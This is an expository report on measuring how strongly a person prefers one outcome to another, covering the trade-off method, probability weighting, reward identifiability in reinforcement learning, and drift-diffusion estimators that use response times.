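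1. The observer offers Ana a choice between two gambles. One pays $4 if it rains and $2 if it does not. The other pays more if it rains but only $1 if it does not.
2. The observer varies the larger amount until she is indifferent. Say this happens at $5.40.
3. The observer puts $5.40 in place of the $4, keeps the $2 and the $1, and finds the next amount that makes her indifferent. The sequence continues in the same way until it covers the range from C to A.

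If w is the weight that Ana gives to rain, her first answer means that

w·u($5.40) + (1 − w)·u($1) = w·u($4) + (1 − w)·u($2)

and therefore

w·[u($5.40) − u($4)] = (1 − w)·[u($2) − u($1)]

The $2, the $1 and the weight do not change, so the right-hand side is the same for every question, and every step in the sequence must be worth the same to her. If the full sequence is $4, $5.40, $7, $9.20, $12 and $15, then B is two steps above C, and A is three steps above B. The ratio of A–B to B–C is 3/2, or 1.5, and u(B) is 2/5, or 0.4. These figures are also right for the pessimistic Ana, although the observer has learned nothing about her pessimism.

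The method works as long as each event's weight stays the same throughout the sequence. In rank-dependent utility, an event's weight depends on whether it gives the better or the worse outcome, so the $1 and the $2 must both be below the whole sequence or both above it. In cumulative prospect theory, the amounts in the sequence must also all be gains or all be losses. The observer cannot choose where the sequence ends, and would usually have to interpolate to place B and A.

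Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on 54 people, who imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose between two operations. With one disease, the first operation gave them 5 years to live and the second gave them 2. With the other, the first operation gave them 6 years, and they stated how many years the second would have to give to make the two operations equally good. Among the 41 people whose answers were usable, the average sequence was 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The first step is 5.3 years and the last is 8.4, so later years were worth less to them.

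The researchers then gave 20 of these people standard gambles between the longest and shortest lives in their own sequences. They ran a similar experiment with returns on an investment. If people maximised expected utility, they would be indifferent at probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for the three points in between. The table compares these probabilities with the actual averages and with the answers implied by the average curve from the meta-analysis.

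| Point in the sequence | Expected utility | Average weighting curve | Answers for years of life | Answers for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

All six averages were significantly higher than expected utility predicts. The average weighting curve can account for the high answers at the third point, but at the first point it predicts answers below the expected utility prediction, so the high answers there must have another cause. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people who have to state a probability pay more attention to probabilities, and so dislike the risk more. If so, correcting for probability weighting alone will not make the standard gamble accurate.

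The experiments do not prove that the trade-off answers were right. The outcomes were imaginary, and the trade-off questions always came first and supplied the outcomes for the other questions, so any bias in the trade-off answers would carry over into the comparison. Sixteen participants gave equally spaced answers to the trade-off questions, perhaps because each extra year or sum of money was worth the same to them, or perhaps because adding the same number every time saved effort. The case for the trade-off method rests mainly on the algebra, which shows that a common distortion does not affect it.

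Its main weakness is that errors accumulate. If Ana says $5.60 when $5.40 would be right, the next question starts from $5.60 and every later amount shifts as well. Wakker and Deneffe expected the ninth answer to have three times the error of the first, if the errors are independent and equally large. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, worked out what happens once the observer sets the two ends of the sequence to 0 and 1. The variance of the utility at step i of n is then

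i·(1 − i/n)·σ² / w²

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in one answer, measured in utility. The variance is largest in the middle, because fixing both ends leaves no room for error there. Suppose σ is 0.02 and Ana gives rain a weight of one half. B is the second of five steps, so its utility has a standard deviation of 0.044. An error of that size in either direction puts the ratio of her gaps anywhere from 1.25 to 1.81. In a standard gamble, where no answer depends on an earlier one, the same σ would give a range of only 1.38 to 1.63 if she took probabilities at face value.

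The observer can reduce both problems by combining the methods. In *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, Abdellaoui (2000) measured utility first and then used it to find each person's weights, without assuming a formula for either. A short version needs only two trade-off steps. The observer then finds the chance of getting the top outcome, and otherwise the bottom one, that Ana considers as good as getting the middle outcome for certain. That chance has a weight of one half for her, whatever its stated value. The observer can use it in certainty-equivalent questions to find the midpoint of any range, with a much shorter chain of answers. Blavatskyy shows that, of the procedures compared, this one gives the smallest total squared error when the observer wants utilities for many outcomes. About 19 outcomes are enough if all types of question are equally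 error-prone and rain has a weight of at most one half.

### What different data reveal about a reward function

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number to every step, a move from one state to another through some action. A trajectory is a whole sequence of steps, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with each later reward discounted by a further factor d. Designers often find it hard to write down a suitable reward function, so they try to infer one from people's judgements or behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the reward function would remain undetermined even with unlimited data.

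If a person chooses between lotteries over trajectories by their expected return, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies with the return as the utility. Her choices fix the returns up to a positive affine transformation. The rewards for single steps are less certain, because different rewards can add up to the same return. Suppose that d is 0.9, and that a robot receives an extra 9 for entering a doorway and loses 10 for leaving it one step later. The loss counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two cancel. In general, one can choose any function Φ of the state (zero in states where a trajectory ends) and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

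R + d·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called potential shaping. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel, except for the value of Φ at the start. If Φ has the same value in every possible starting state, all returns shift by the same amount, so no choice between lotteries changes.

Skalse and colleagues prove results of this kind for many types of data, and the table gives the main ones. "Uniform shaping" means potential shaping that shifts all returns by the same amount. A step is unreachable if no trajectory from a starting state can include it.

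| Data | What remains undetermined about the reward function |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of fragments of trajectories, with logistic noise | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with logistic noise | Uniform shaping; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Comparisons of lotteries over whole trajectories | Uniform shaping; rewards for unreachable steps; the unit |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, without noise | At least as much as for lotteries |
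| All the actions that are optimal in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Noisy comparisons determine more than perfect ones because, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of each choice shows the size of the gap between the options. If the noise is logistic with a known spread, the data determine even the unit, but this depends on the exact form of the noise. Choices between lotteries determine the ratios of the gaps between returns without any noise. They leave only the unit undetermined, and the unit doesn't affect which behaviour is best. This method assumes that people weigh returns by their stated probabilities.

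Much of what remains undetermined is harmless. If the program will act in the environment the data came from, most types of data are sufficient to find the best behaviour. Noiseless comparisons are an exception when that environment involves chance, because they give only the order of the outcomes, which is not enough to determine the best choice in cases like Ana's surprise dish.

A change of environment is a bigger problem for rewards inferred from behaviour. Suppose an action leads to one of two results equally often. Rewards of 5 and 5 have the same average as rewards of 10 and 0, so a demonstrator would act the same way in either case. If the first result always occurs in the new environment, the action is worth 5 under one reward function and 10 under the other. Skalse and colleagues show that the learned reward can be almost arbitrary wherever the chances of each result differ between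 the two environments. Comparisons of lotteries over trajectories avoid this problem because each trajectory includes the results of its actions, but they still cannot determine the reward for a step that was unreachable in the original environment.

These proofs assume that people choose exactly as the model describes, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely. If the pessimistic Ana compared lotteries over trajectories, a learning algorithm that assumes expected utility would produce the same error as the observer with the standard gamble, assigning 0.5 to a trajectory whose value to her is 0.4. Asking her more questions of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

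## Does a scale from lotteries measure strength of preference or attitude to risk?

The trade-off method deals with distorted probabilities. But even if Ana took every probability at face value and never made a mistake, her choices between gambles might depend on how she feels about taking chances, as well as on how much she prefers one dish to another.

Let v be Ana's riskless value function, the scale of strength of preference that an observer would get from her comparisons of gaps between sure dishes. Let u be her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which the observer gets from her choices between lotteries. Both scales rank the dishes in the same order, so there is some increasing function f for which

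u = f(v)

If both scales are 0 at C and 1 at A, and v(B) = 0.5, then the gaps A–B and B–C are equal on v. If f is the square root, u(B) is about 0.71, so in the standard gamble Ana is indifferent between B and a 71% chance of A. An observer who mistook u for v would conclude that her preference for B over C is 2.4 times as strong as her preference for A over B.

More lotteries would not expose the mistake. Probability weighting makes a person's answers inconsistent with expected utility, but f does not, because Ana still maximises the expected value of u and satisfies every axiom. She finds a 50% chance of B as good as a 35% chance of A, just as a utility of 0.71 predicts. All her lottery choices fit each row of this table equally well:

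| v(B) | f | Ratio of A–B to B–C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | square root | 1 |
| 0.71 | straight line | 0.41 |
| 0.84 | square | 0.19 |

With a suitable f, any other value of v(B) between 0 and 1 would fit too.

### Treating f as an attitude to risk

Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, proposed measuring u and v separately and treating f as the person's attitude to risk. Their example is someone who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight or none. Economists would normally call her risk averse, because she would settle for three oranges when the gamble yields four on average. Suppose she considers the step from none to three as large as the step from three to eight. Then three oranges are halfway up her scale of value, and the declining value of extra oranges fully explains her choice. Dyer and Sarin call her relatively risk neutral. If four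 oranges were halfway, she would be relatively risk averse. If two were halfway, she would be relatively risk prone, although still risk averse in the usual sense.

The usual measure of risk aversion at an amount x is −u″(x)/u′(x), which shows how sharply u bends. Differentiating u(x) = f(v(x)) twice splits it into two parts:

−u″(x)/u′(x) = −v″(x)/v′(x) + v′(x)·[−f″(v)/f′(v)]

The first part shows how fast extra oranges lose value, the second comes from the attitude to risk, and the two can cancel out. Someone who always picks the gamble with the most oranges on average has a straight-line u. If the value of oranges to her grows only with the square root of their number, f must square that value, so she is relatively risk prone by just enough to offset the falling value of each extra orange. Someone who saw only her gambles would think the eighth orange mattered as much to her as the first.

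If f is a stable trait, an observer could measure it once and use it elsewhere. Dyer and Sarin imagine a car buyer who can answer lottery questions about cost but not about appearance. The observer would find u and v for cost, work out f, and apply it to the buyer's values for appearance. The same f would also convert lottery utilities back into strengths of preference. David Bell and Howard Raiffa argued that a rational person's relative risk attitude should be constant, which for someone relatively risk averse means that

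u = (1 − e^(−kv)) / (1 − e^(−k))

with k above zero. One dish with a known place on both scales would then determine k. If v(B) is 0.5 and u(B) is 0.71, k is about 1.76, and another dish with a utility of 0.43 has a value of 0.25. If f is really the square root, the second dish has a value of only 0.185, so the conversion depends on the assumed shape of f. Dyer and Sarin offered the idea that f is the same for different goods only as a conjecture to test.

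The observer can also mistake measurement error for an attitude to risk. The observer calculates f from the difference between u and v, so an error in either causes an error in f. With the average weighting curve from the meta-analysis, the standard gamble turns values of 0.9 and 0.2 into utilities of 0.96 and 0.12, even if Ana's f is a straight line. The observer would conclude that she is relatively risk averse about the first dish and relatively risk prone about the second.

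### Why the lottery axioms leave the question open

Some theorists hold that u is meant to predict choices between gambles and need not measure strength of preference. Daniel Ellsberg took this position in 1954. According to Dyer and Sarin, he and Peter Fishburn refused to define strength of preference by lotteries because risk plays no part in the axioms for strength of preference. Econlib quotes William Baumol's 1958 argument that, in the sense earlier economists gave to utility, the von Neumann–Morgenstern index "turns out to be just an ordinal measure".

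They were disputing a simple piece of algebra. Suppose that Ana prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x. Then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x)

and therefore

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z)

Many economists took the second line to mean that she prefers w to x more strongly than she prefers y to z. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that rearranging an inequality cannot give it a new meaning. Baccelli and Mongin explain that differences in u can mean only what follows from the axioms behind u, and those axioms are about how she ranks lotteries. They can be read as describing attitudes to risk, but none of them is about how strongly she prefers one sure outcome to another.

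Baccelli and Mongin also point out that u is an interval scale only if the observer insists on representing Ana's preferences by expected utility. The exponential of expected utility would rank the lotteries in the same order. A scale built from comparisons of gaps also depends on a similar convention, because the observer could replace v by e^v and compare ratios instead of differences. But that scale has the advantage that Ana's judgements were directly about strength of preference.

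Luce and Raiffa seem right that u and v can differ without Ana being irrational. But their objection can't establish that u and v actually differ, since she might satisfy a further axiom that makes them equal.

### The case for a single scale

John Harsanyi held that preferences between lotteries should depend only on how strongly a person prefers some outcomes to others. To see the appeal of this view, suppose that Ana can either have B for certain or toss a coin that gives her A on heads and C on tails. If she gambles, she gains the gap between A and B on heads and loses the gap between B and C on tails. Heads and tails are equally likely, so it seems that she should gamble exactly when the first gap is larger. If the gaps are equal, she seems to have no reason to insist on a 71% chance of A.

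For an experiment published in 1957, Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel needed an event that people would treat as having exactly even odds. According to Baccelli and Mongin, their subjects seemed to care whether a coin landed heads or tails and whether a die showed an odd or an even number. The experimenters ended up using a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its sides.

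Harsanyi's view also requires a further condition. In *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* (1982), Rakesh Sarin showed that lottery utilities measure strength of preference if the strength of a person's preference between two outcomes in one state of the world does not depend on what she would get in the others. For example, if Ana gets dish A instead of dish B when a coin lands heads, the size of that improvement must not depend on which dish she would get on tails.

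Ana fails this condition if her f is the square root. We can give each coin toss the value of the sure dish that she finds equally good. When tails brings C, changing the heads dish from B to A raises that value from 0.125 to 0.25. When tails brings A, the same change raises it from 0.73 to 1, an increase more than twice as large. Independence, the axiom about mixing lotteries, requires only that the change be an improvement in both cases.

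The argument for independence was that a dish that never arrives should not affect the comparison. Anyone who accepts this for the order of lotteries has some reason, though not a conclusive one, to accept it for the size of an improvement too. Ana may want to guard against a bad lunch more than her strength of preference between sure dishes would suggest, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms permit that. Harsanyi's view therefore looks more like an extra principle about how people ought to treat risk than a consequence of expected utility.

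### Whether strength of preference has to show up in choices

Other economists would reject the question. Pareto concluded that consumers' judgments about which of two changes would satisfy them more were too imprecise for science. When Oskar Lange revived such comparisons in 1934, Roy Allen replied that only introspection could support them, because nobody could express them in terms of acts of choice. On this view, if two descriptions of Ana predict the same choices, the difference between them has no meaning for economics. An economist could still call u her strength of preference, but only as a definition.

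The descriptions predict the same choices between lotteries but may predict different choices elsewhere. For example, Ana's lunch vouchers let her upgrade either Monday's B to A or Tuesday's C to B. If her values for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, she should be indifferent. If they are 1, 0.71 and 0, she should upgrade Tuesday. The observer could therefore tell the first row of the earlier table from the second without asking about gaps or using gambles.

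Baccelli and Mongin think exchanges like these are the best way to connect strength of preference with choice. However, comparing two downgrades would mean forcing Ana to accept one of them. They reply that experimenters routinely put people in artificial situations, and that the observer can instead reverse both exchanges and ask about the upgrades.

But exchanges have a problem much like the one with lotteries. They measure strength of preference only if the value of one lunch does not depend on the other. If Ana dislikes having one good lunch and one bad one, the vouchers measure that dislike along with the strength of her preferences. Allen was right that no choice reveals strength of preference without some assumption, but that seems a poor reason to ignore strength of preference if different methods, each with its own assumption, give similar scales.

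### Experiments that measured both scales

Early comparisons suggested that u and v differ. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* (Smidts, 1997) measured both for 253 farmers facing uncertain prices, in two consecutive years, and concluded that risk attitude and strength of preference are distinct. A difference between u and v need not come from f, though, because lottery methods also give different results from one another. *Resolving inconsistencies in utility measurement under risk* (2007) compared five of them and found clear violations of expected utility. In 1983, Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville had found that the differences between lottery methods were as large as the difference between lottery and riskless scales.

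Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, therefore compared direct judgements of strength with several lottery methods. They interviewed 50 economics students in France individually and excluded three who gave erratic answers. Everyone began with the trade-off method. Each gamble offered a one-third chance of a larger prize and otherwise paid 2,000 francs in one gamble and 1,000 francs in the other. Starting from 5,000 francs (about $850), the students produced six steps of equal utility.

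The participants also built a sequence without gambles. They started from the first step of their own trade-off sequence and named the amount that would make the next improvement as large as the first. They continued this way to a sixth step. The average answers, in francs, were as follows.

| Step | Trade-off method | Direct judgements of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 (the same by design) |
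| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the five differences was statistically significant, but all went in the same direction. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that the students overweighted the first step in the direct judgements because they kept using it as a yardstick. If that step is left out, the last step is 1.73 times as long as the second in the direct judgements and 1.57 times as long in the trade-off answers, so the two scales are similar in shape but not identical.

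The students might have used the same rule of thumb for both sequences. To check this, the last 34 of them also answered certainty-equivalent questions, in which they stated the sure amount that was as good as a given gamble. The resulting utilities agreed with the other two scales when the larger prize had a chance of one third, but expected utility gave quite different results when the chance was two thirds. The next table shows the average sure amounts. Its last column gives each amount's value on the average scale from the direct judgements, rescaled to run from 0 at 5,000 francs to 1 at 26,810. Values between the steps of that scale are read off straight lines joining them.

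| Average sure amount | Utility under expected utility | Utility after correcting for probability weighting | Place on the directly judged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,976 francs | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 13,329 francs | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 18,205 francs | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Under expected utility, the lottery scale is about 0.2 too high at each point. In earlier experiments, people typically treated a chance of two thirds as if it were 0.51. Correcting for this reduces the difference to between 0.03 and 0.07. Part of the remaining difference comes from the straight lines, which place the amounts slightly too low because value rises along a curve. Abdellaoui and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that all four methods measured the same utility before the correction, but not after it.

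Their explanation is that, under expected utility, the shape of u has to account for a person's whole attitude to risk. Once probability weighting accounts for part of it, f may be close to a straight line. They cite a similar result for health by Peep Stalmeier and Thom Bezembinder, who in 1999 compared judgements about the share of time a person spends with migraine. These results favour Harsanyi's conclusion for corrected utilities, but they don't support treating uncorrected answers from a standard gamble as strengths of preference.

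The evidence is much weaker for any one person. Abdellaoui and colleagues applied the same weighting curve to everyone, and their analyses of individuals were inconclusive because the answers were so noisy. With 47 people, the study could also easily have missed a modest average difference. The students received a flat fee of 150 francs and imagined the larger sums. The researchers chose sums too large for them to pay out because utility is nearly linear over small ones.

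There is also a reason to expect these two methods in particular to agree. In each trade-off question, a student weighs the improvement in the larger prize against the loss of 1,000 francs in the other outcome. Abdellaoui and colleagues think this prompts people to compare gaps, as the direct questions do. People may not compare gaps when they consider an ordinary gamble.

### What an observer has to assume

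An observer who reads Ana's lottery utilities as strengths of preference has to assume that they are free of probability weighting and that her f is a straight line. The trade-off method ensures that the first assumption holds if her weights stay constant. The second amounts to Sarin's condition. The averages from the French students make it plausible but don't show that it holds for Ana.

A weaker assumption is sometimes enough. Suppose the observer assumes only that Ana is not relatively risk prone, so that f is a straight line or bends downwards like the square root. Then v(B) can't be higher than u(B). If her corrected utility for B is 0.4, the gap A–B is at least 1.5 times the gap B–C, so she prefers A to B more strongly than B to C. The observer still can't tell how much more strongly, because the ratio would be 5.25 if f were the square root. If her utility for B is 0.71, however,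 v(B) could be anything from just above 0 to 0.71, and either gap could be the larger. Asking her directly which gap is larger would then tell the observer more than any number of further gambles.

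## How does the drift-diffusion model turn response times into strength of preference?

The time Ana takes to choose between two sure dishes is another clue to how strong her preference is, and a canteen with an ordering screen can record it at almost no cost. But she may decide quickly either because her preference is strong or because she is in a hurry.

Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, found both effects. They asked people to choose between pairs of films, mathematicians and other items. Students took about 2 seconds to choose between Carl Gauss and Guillaume de l'Hôpital, and 89% of their choices went to Gauss. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, and 41% of those choices went to *The Godfather*. Online workers, who were unsupervised and probably paying less attention, answered faster than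 the students overall (2.1 seconds on average against 3.2), but their choices were closer to an even split.

An observer therefore needs a model that separates how strongly Ana prefers a dish from how carefully she decides. The standard one is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 to explain how people retrieve memories.

### How the model works

Suppose that Ana has to choose between B and C. In the model, she does so as follows.

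1. She looks at the screen and takes in the two dishes.
2. She begins to weigh them. Her evidence starts at zero, where it favours neither dish. Positive values favour B and negative values favour C.
3. The evidence drifts at an average speed of v per second, which is positive if she prefers B. Noise with a standard deviation of σ per second also pushes it up and down.
4. She stops as soon as the evidence reaches one of two boundaries. At +b she chooses B, and at −b she chooses C.
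5. She moves her hand and presses the button.

(In this section v stands for drift, and not for the riskless value function.) After t seconds of weighing, her evidence is

v·t + σ·W(t)

where W(t) is a standard Brownian motion, a continuous random path that starts at zero and has variance t after t seconds. If v and σ are both 1, the evidence moves by 0.1 towards B in an average tenth of a second, but the noise over that time has a standard deviation of 0.32. The evidence therefore often moves the wrong way, and sometimes it reaches −b first. Ana then takes C even though she prefers B.

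Her recorded response time is the sum of the time to take in the options, the time to decide, and the time to carry out the response (*A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making*). Psychologists call the first and third parts together non-decision time. The formulas below leave it out until the end of the section.

A larger drift and a higher boundary (more caution) both make Ana more consistent, but a larger drift makes her faster and a higher boundary makes her slower. The online workers were faster and less consistent than the students, as they would be with lower boundaries. Weaker preferences would have made them slower. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) reviews experiments that change one component at a time. For example, making the task harder lowers the drift, and telling people to be quick lowers the boundary.

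### Recovering the drift and the boundary

The observer sees only which dish Ana takes and when. With σ set to 1, the probability that she takes B and her mean decision time are

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

E[T] = (b/v)·tanh(bv)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If she is indifferent, v is zero and the mean time is b². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model, with 2bv in place of the utility difference.

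The second formula follows from the first. When Ana stops, her evidence is at b with probability P and at −b otherwise, which averages b(2P − 1). Since the noise averages zero, the evidence at that moment must also average the drift multiplied by the mean time. So

b(2P − 1) = v·E[T]

and 2P − 1 is equal to tanh(bv).

Choices alone reveal only the product of b and v. A careful person with a weak preference and a hasty person with a strong one can make the same choices, but the careful person takes much longer.

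| Boundary b | Drift v | Probability of choosing B | Mean decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 3.05 |

Suppose that Ana chooses B over C 88% of the time, with a mean decision time of 0.76 seconds. The log-odds of her choosing B, ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99, equal 2bv, so bv is about 1. Dividing the mean decision time by 2P − 1, where P = 0.88, gives b/v = 0.76/0.76 = 1. Since the product and the ratio are both about 1, b and v are each about 1.

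If Ana were equally careful with every pair, the observer could compare drifts without her times, because dividing one log-odds by another would cancel b. But suppose she chooses between B and C on quiet days, with a boundary of 1, and between A and B in the lunchtime rush, with a boundary of 0.5. Her drifts are 1 for B over C and 1.5 for A over B. She then takes A over B only 82% of the time, so an observer who saw only her choices would think this was the weaker preference. The observer can correct this mistake using her mean decision time of 0.21 seconds, which gives a b/v of one third. Combined with a bv of 0.75, this yields the correct drift of 1.5.

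### When one dish nearly always wins

Response times also help when choices are almost unanimous. Suppose that b is 1 and that Ana's drift is 2.5 when she compares A with C, and 5 when she compares A with having no lunch. She picks A with probability 0.993 in the first case and 0.99995 in the second. In 100 choices of each kind, she would almost certainly pick A over no lunch every time, and there is about an even chance that she would pick A over C every time too. The observer could easily see her pick A all 100 times in both comparisons.

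Her mean decision times are 0.39 and 0.20 seconds. With 100 choices of each kind, the standard errors of these means are about 0.024 and 0.009, so the observer is very unlikely to confuse them. Even 20 choices of each kind would usually be enough.

The next table uses the variance formulas in *Preference Learning with Response Time* to show how many choices this saves. It gives the approximate number of choices needed for a standard error of 10% of the drift when Ana chooses repeatedly between the same two options and the observer knows that b is 1.

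| Drift | Probability of choosing the better dish | Mean decision time (seconds) | Choices needed without times | Choices needed with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 510 | 430 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 240 | 130 |
| 2.5 | 0.993 | 0.39 | 600 | 41 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.20 | 22,000 | 20 |

Without response times, the observer learns about a strong preference mainly from Ana's rare mistakes, and at a drift of 5 she makes about one mistake in 22,000 choices. When preferences are weak, response times barely change with the drift. If the drift falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the mean decision time rises by only 1%, from 0.987 to 0.997 seconds, while the probability that she chooses the option she prefers falls from 0.60 to 0.55.

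### What a drift of 1 means

So far σ has been 1. For any other value, the formulas become

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv/σ²))

E[T] = (b/v)·tanh(bv/σ²)

Doubling the drift v, the boundary b and the noise σ together changes neither the choice probability P nor the mean response time. Every path of evidence becomes twice as high and the boundaries move twice as far out, so each path reaches the same boundary at the same time. Individual choices and response times also stay the same, so even trial-by-trial data can't determine the scale of the three parameters. *Measuring Utility with Diffusion Models* (Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues, 2023) sets σ to the square root of 2, which removes the 2 from the formula for P and means that its drifts describe the same behaviour in a different unit.

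The observer therefore measures drift in units of the person's own noise. A drift of 1 means that Ana's evidence moves, on average, one standard deviation of her noise in one second. If her noise halved and nothing else changed, the observer would report a drift and a boundary twice as large, even though Ana would not prefer B any more strongly.

Setting σ to 1 for one pair of dishes is only a choice of unit, like setting u(A) to 1 and u(C) to 0, but setting it to 1 for every pair assumes that all pairs are equally noisy. Suppose Ana finds an unfamiliar pair of dishes twice as noisy as a familiar pair, and her drift is twice as large. An observer who sets σ to 1 for both pairs will find equal drifts. The ratio v/b avoids this problem, because it equals (2P − 1)/E[T] whatever σ is. But using v/b to compare drifts requires assuming instead that Ana is equally cautious with both pairs, so that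 her boundary b stays the same.

### From drift to utility

The model describes how evidence accumulates, and nothing in it requires the drift to measure strength of preference. That takes a further assumption:

v = k·[u(x) − u(y)]

where k is positive and the same for every pair. With this assumption, choices and times between sure dishes distinguish the two descriptions of Ana from the start of this report. The table uses k = 0.25 and b = 1.

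| Pair | Drift if utilities are 10, 4, 0 | Choice probability and mean time | Drift if utilities are 10, 9, 0 | Choice probability and mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.5 | 0.95; 0.60 s | 0.25 | 0.62; 0.98 s |
| B over C | 1 | 0.88; 0.76 s | 2.25 | 0.99; 0.43 s |
| A over C | 2.5 | 0.99; 0.39 s | 2.5 | 0.99; 0.39 s |

Part of the assumption can be tested. The drifts for A over B and B over C must add up to the drift for A over C, as 1.5 and 1 add up to 2.5. Berlinghieri and colleagues show that drifts are differences in some function u exactly when they add up in this way for all options. Once σ is fixed, the drifts determine u up to an additive constant.

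But u need not be strength of preference, just as lottery utilities need not be. Ana's drifts would also add up if they were differences between the square roots of the dishes' places on her riskless scale. To rule this out, the observer must assume that equal gaps in strength always produce equal drifts. A gap twice as large consists of two equal gaps, and since drifts add up, its drift must then be twice as large.

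Berlinghieri and colleagues estimated u in two experiments where the value of each option was known. In one, people first learned how often each of six Japanese characters paid a fixed reward, with chances between 20% and 80%, and then chose repeatedly between pairs of characters. In the other, they chose between grids of coloured squares, with each colour worth a different sum. The estimated utilities rose linearly with the chance of a reward, and slightly faster than linearly with money. So equal differences in the chance of winning produced roughly equal drifts at the bottom and the top of the range. However, people chose between two high-value options faster than the model predicts.

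This study estimates the ratios between utility gaps entirely from choices. The method first adjusts the log-odds so that they add up, then uses response times only to find a single boundary for all pairs. Unlike the next two methods, it does not use response times to estimate more precisely how one strong preference compares with another.

### Two estimators

The simple inversion needs a choice frequency and a mean time for every pair, so Ana must face each pair many times. In data for training AI models, a pair often appears only once. Researchers then have to estimate a rule that gives the drift for any pair from a description of its options. The rule may be linear, such as a weighted sum of differences in price, saltiness and portion size, or it may be a neural network. Both methods below rest on the identity

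E[Y] / E[T] = v/b

where Y is +1 if the person chooses the first option and −1 if she chooses the second, so that its average is 2P − 1. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also combines choices and times in this way to obtain a signal that is linear in the reward.

Ayush Sawarni, Sahasrajit Sarmasarkar and Vasilis Syrgkanis developed the first method in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. Take b to be 1 and let r be the rule's estimate of the drift. An obvious way to fit the rule is to minimise the average of

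(Y − r·t)²

where t is a prediction of the mean decision time for that pair, which comes from a separate auxiliary model. The trouble is that any error in t goes straight into r. Suppose that the true drift is 1 and the true mean time is 0.76, but the auxiliary model predicts 0.84. The minimum is then at 0.76/0.84, or 0.90, so an error of about 10% in the time causes an error of about 10% in the drift.

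Sawarni and colleagues add a correction that uses the actual response time T and a rough first estimate of the drift, r₀, which can come from choices alone. They minimise the average of

(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²

If t is too high, T − t is negative on average, and the middle term makes up for most of the error. Suppose that the first estimate is also poor, at 1.2. The minimum is now at

[0.76 − (0.76 − 0.84)·1.2] / 0.84 = 1.02

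so two errors of 10% and 20% leave an error of only 2%. In general, the remaining error is the product of the error in t and the error in r₀, divided by t. It disappears if either of them is correct. Statisticians call a loss with this kind of tolerance Neyman-orthogonal.

For a linear rule, Sawarni and colleagues prove that with enough data the estimate becomes as precise as if the researchers had known the true mean time for every pair. The auxiliary estimates can improve more slowly than the final one, provided that the error in the predicted times shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of choices, and the product of the errors in the two auxiliary estimates shrinks faster than 1/√n. As preferences become stronger, the variance of the final estimate grows roughly in proportion to the drift, whereas with choices alone it grows exponentially. If the boundary b is unknown, a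 variant of the method estimates v/b with the same guarantee, and this ratio is enough to compare gaps when b is constant.

The experiments agree with the theory, but all their response times are simulated. In one, a random neural network supplied the true drifts for 2,000 pairs, and the researchers treated the boundary as unknown. With a boundary of 0.5, the mean squared error was 13.1 using choices alone, 10.3 with the simpler loss and 9.3 with the corrected one. With a boundary of 2.5, where choices are closer to unanimous, the errors were 20.2, 13.2 and 10.1. When choosing the better option in new pairs, the two losses that used times did about equally well, and both beat choices alone. The corrected loss also had the lowest error in a test on a large collection of AI-generated images, where a scoring program replaced people and the researchers generated its choices and times from the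 drift-diffusion model. These results show that the method works when the model is true, but they don't show that people's response times follow the model.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, avoid auxiliary estimates. With g as the rule's estimate of v/b, they minimise the average of

T·g²/2 − Y·g

For any one pair, the minimum is where E[T]·g = E[Y], so g = v/b. Because T appears in the expression only once, unsquared, its average replaces the predicted time used in the other method. The minimum stays in the same place if Ana's evidence starts at a random point instead of zero, as long as the starting points average zero, but a constant leaning towards one option would shift it.

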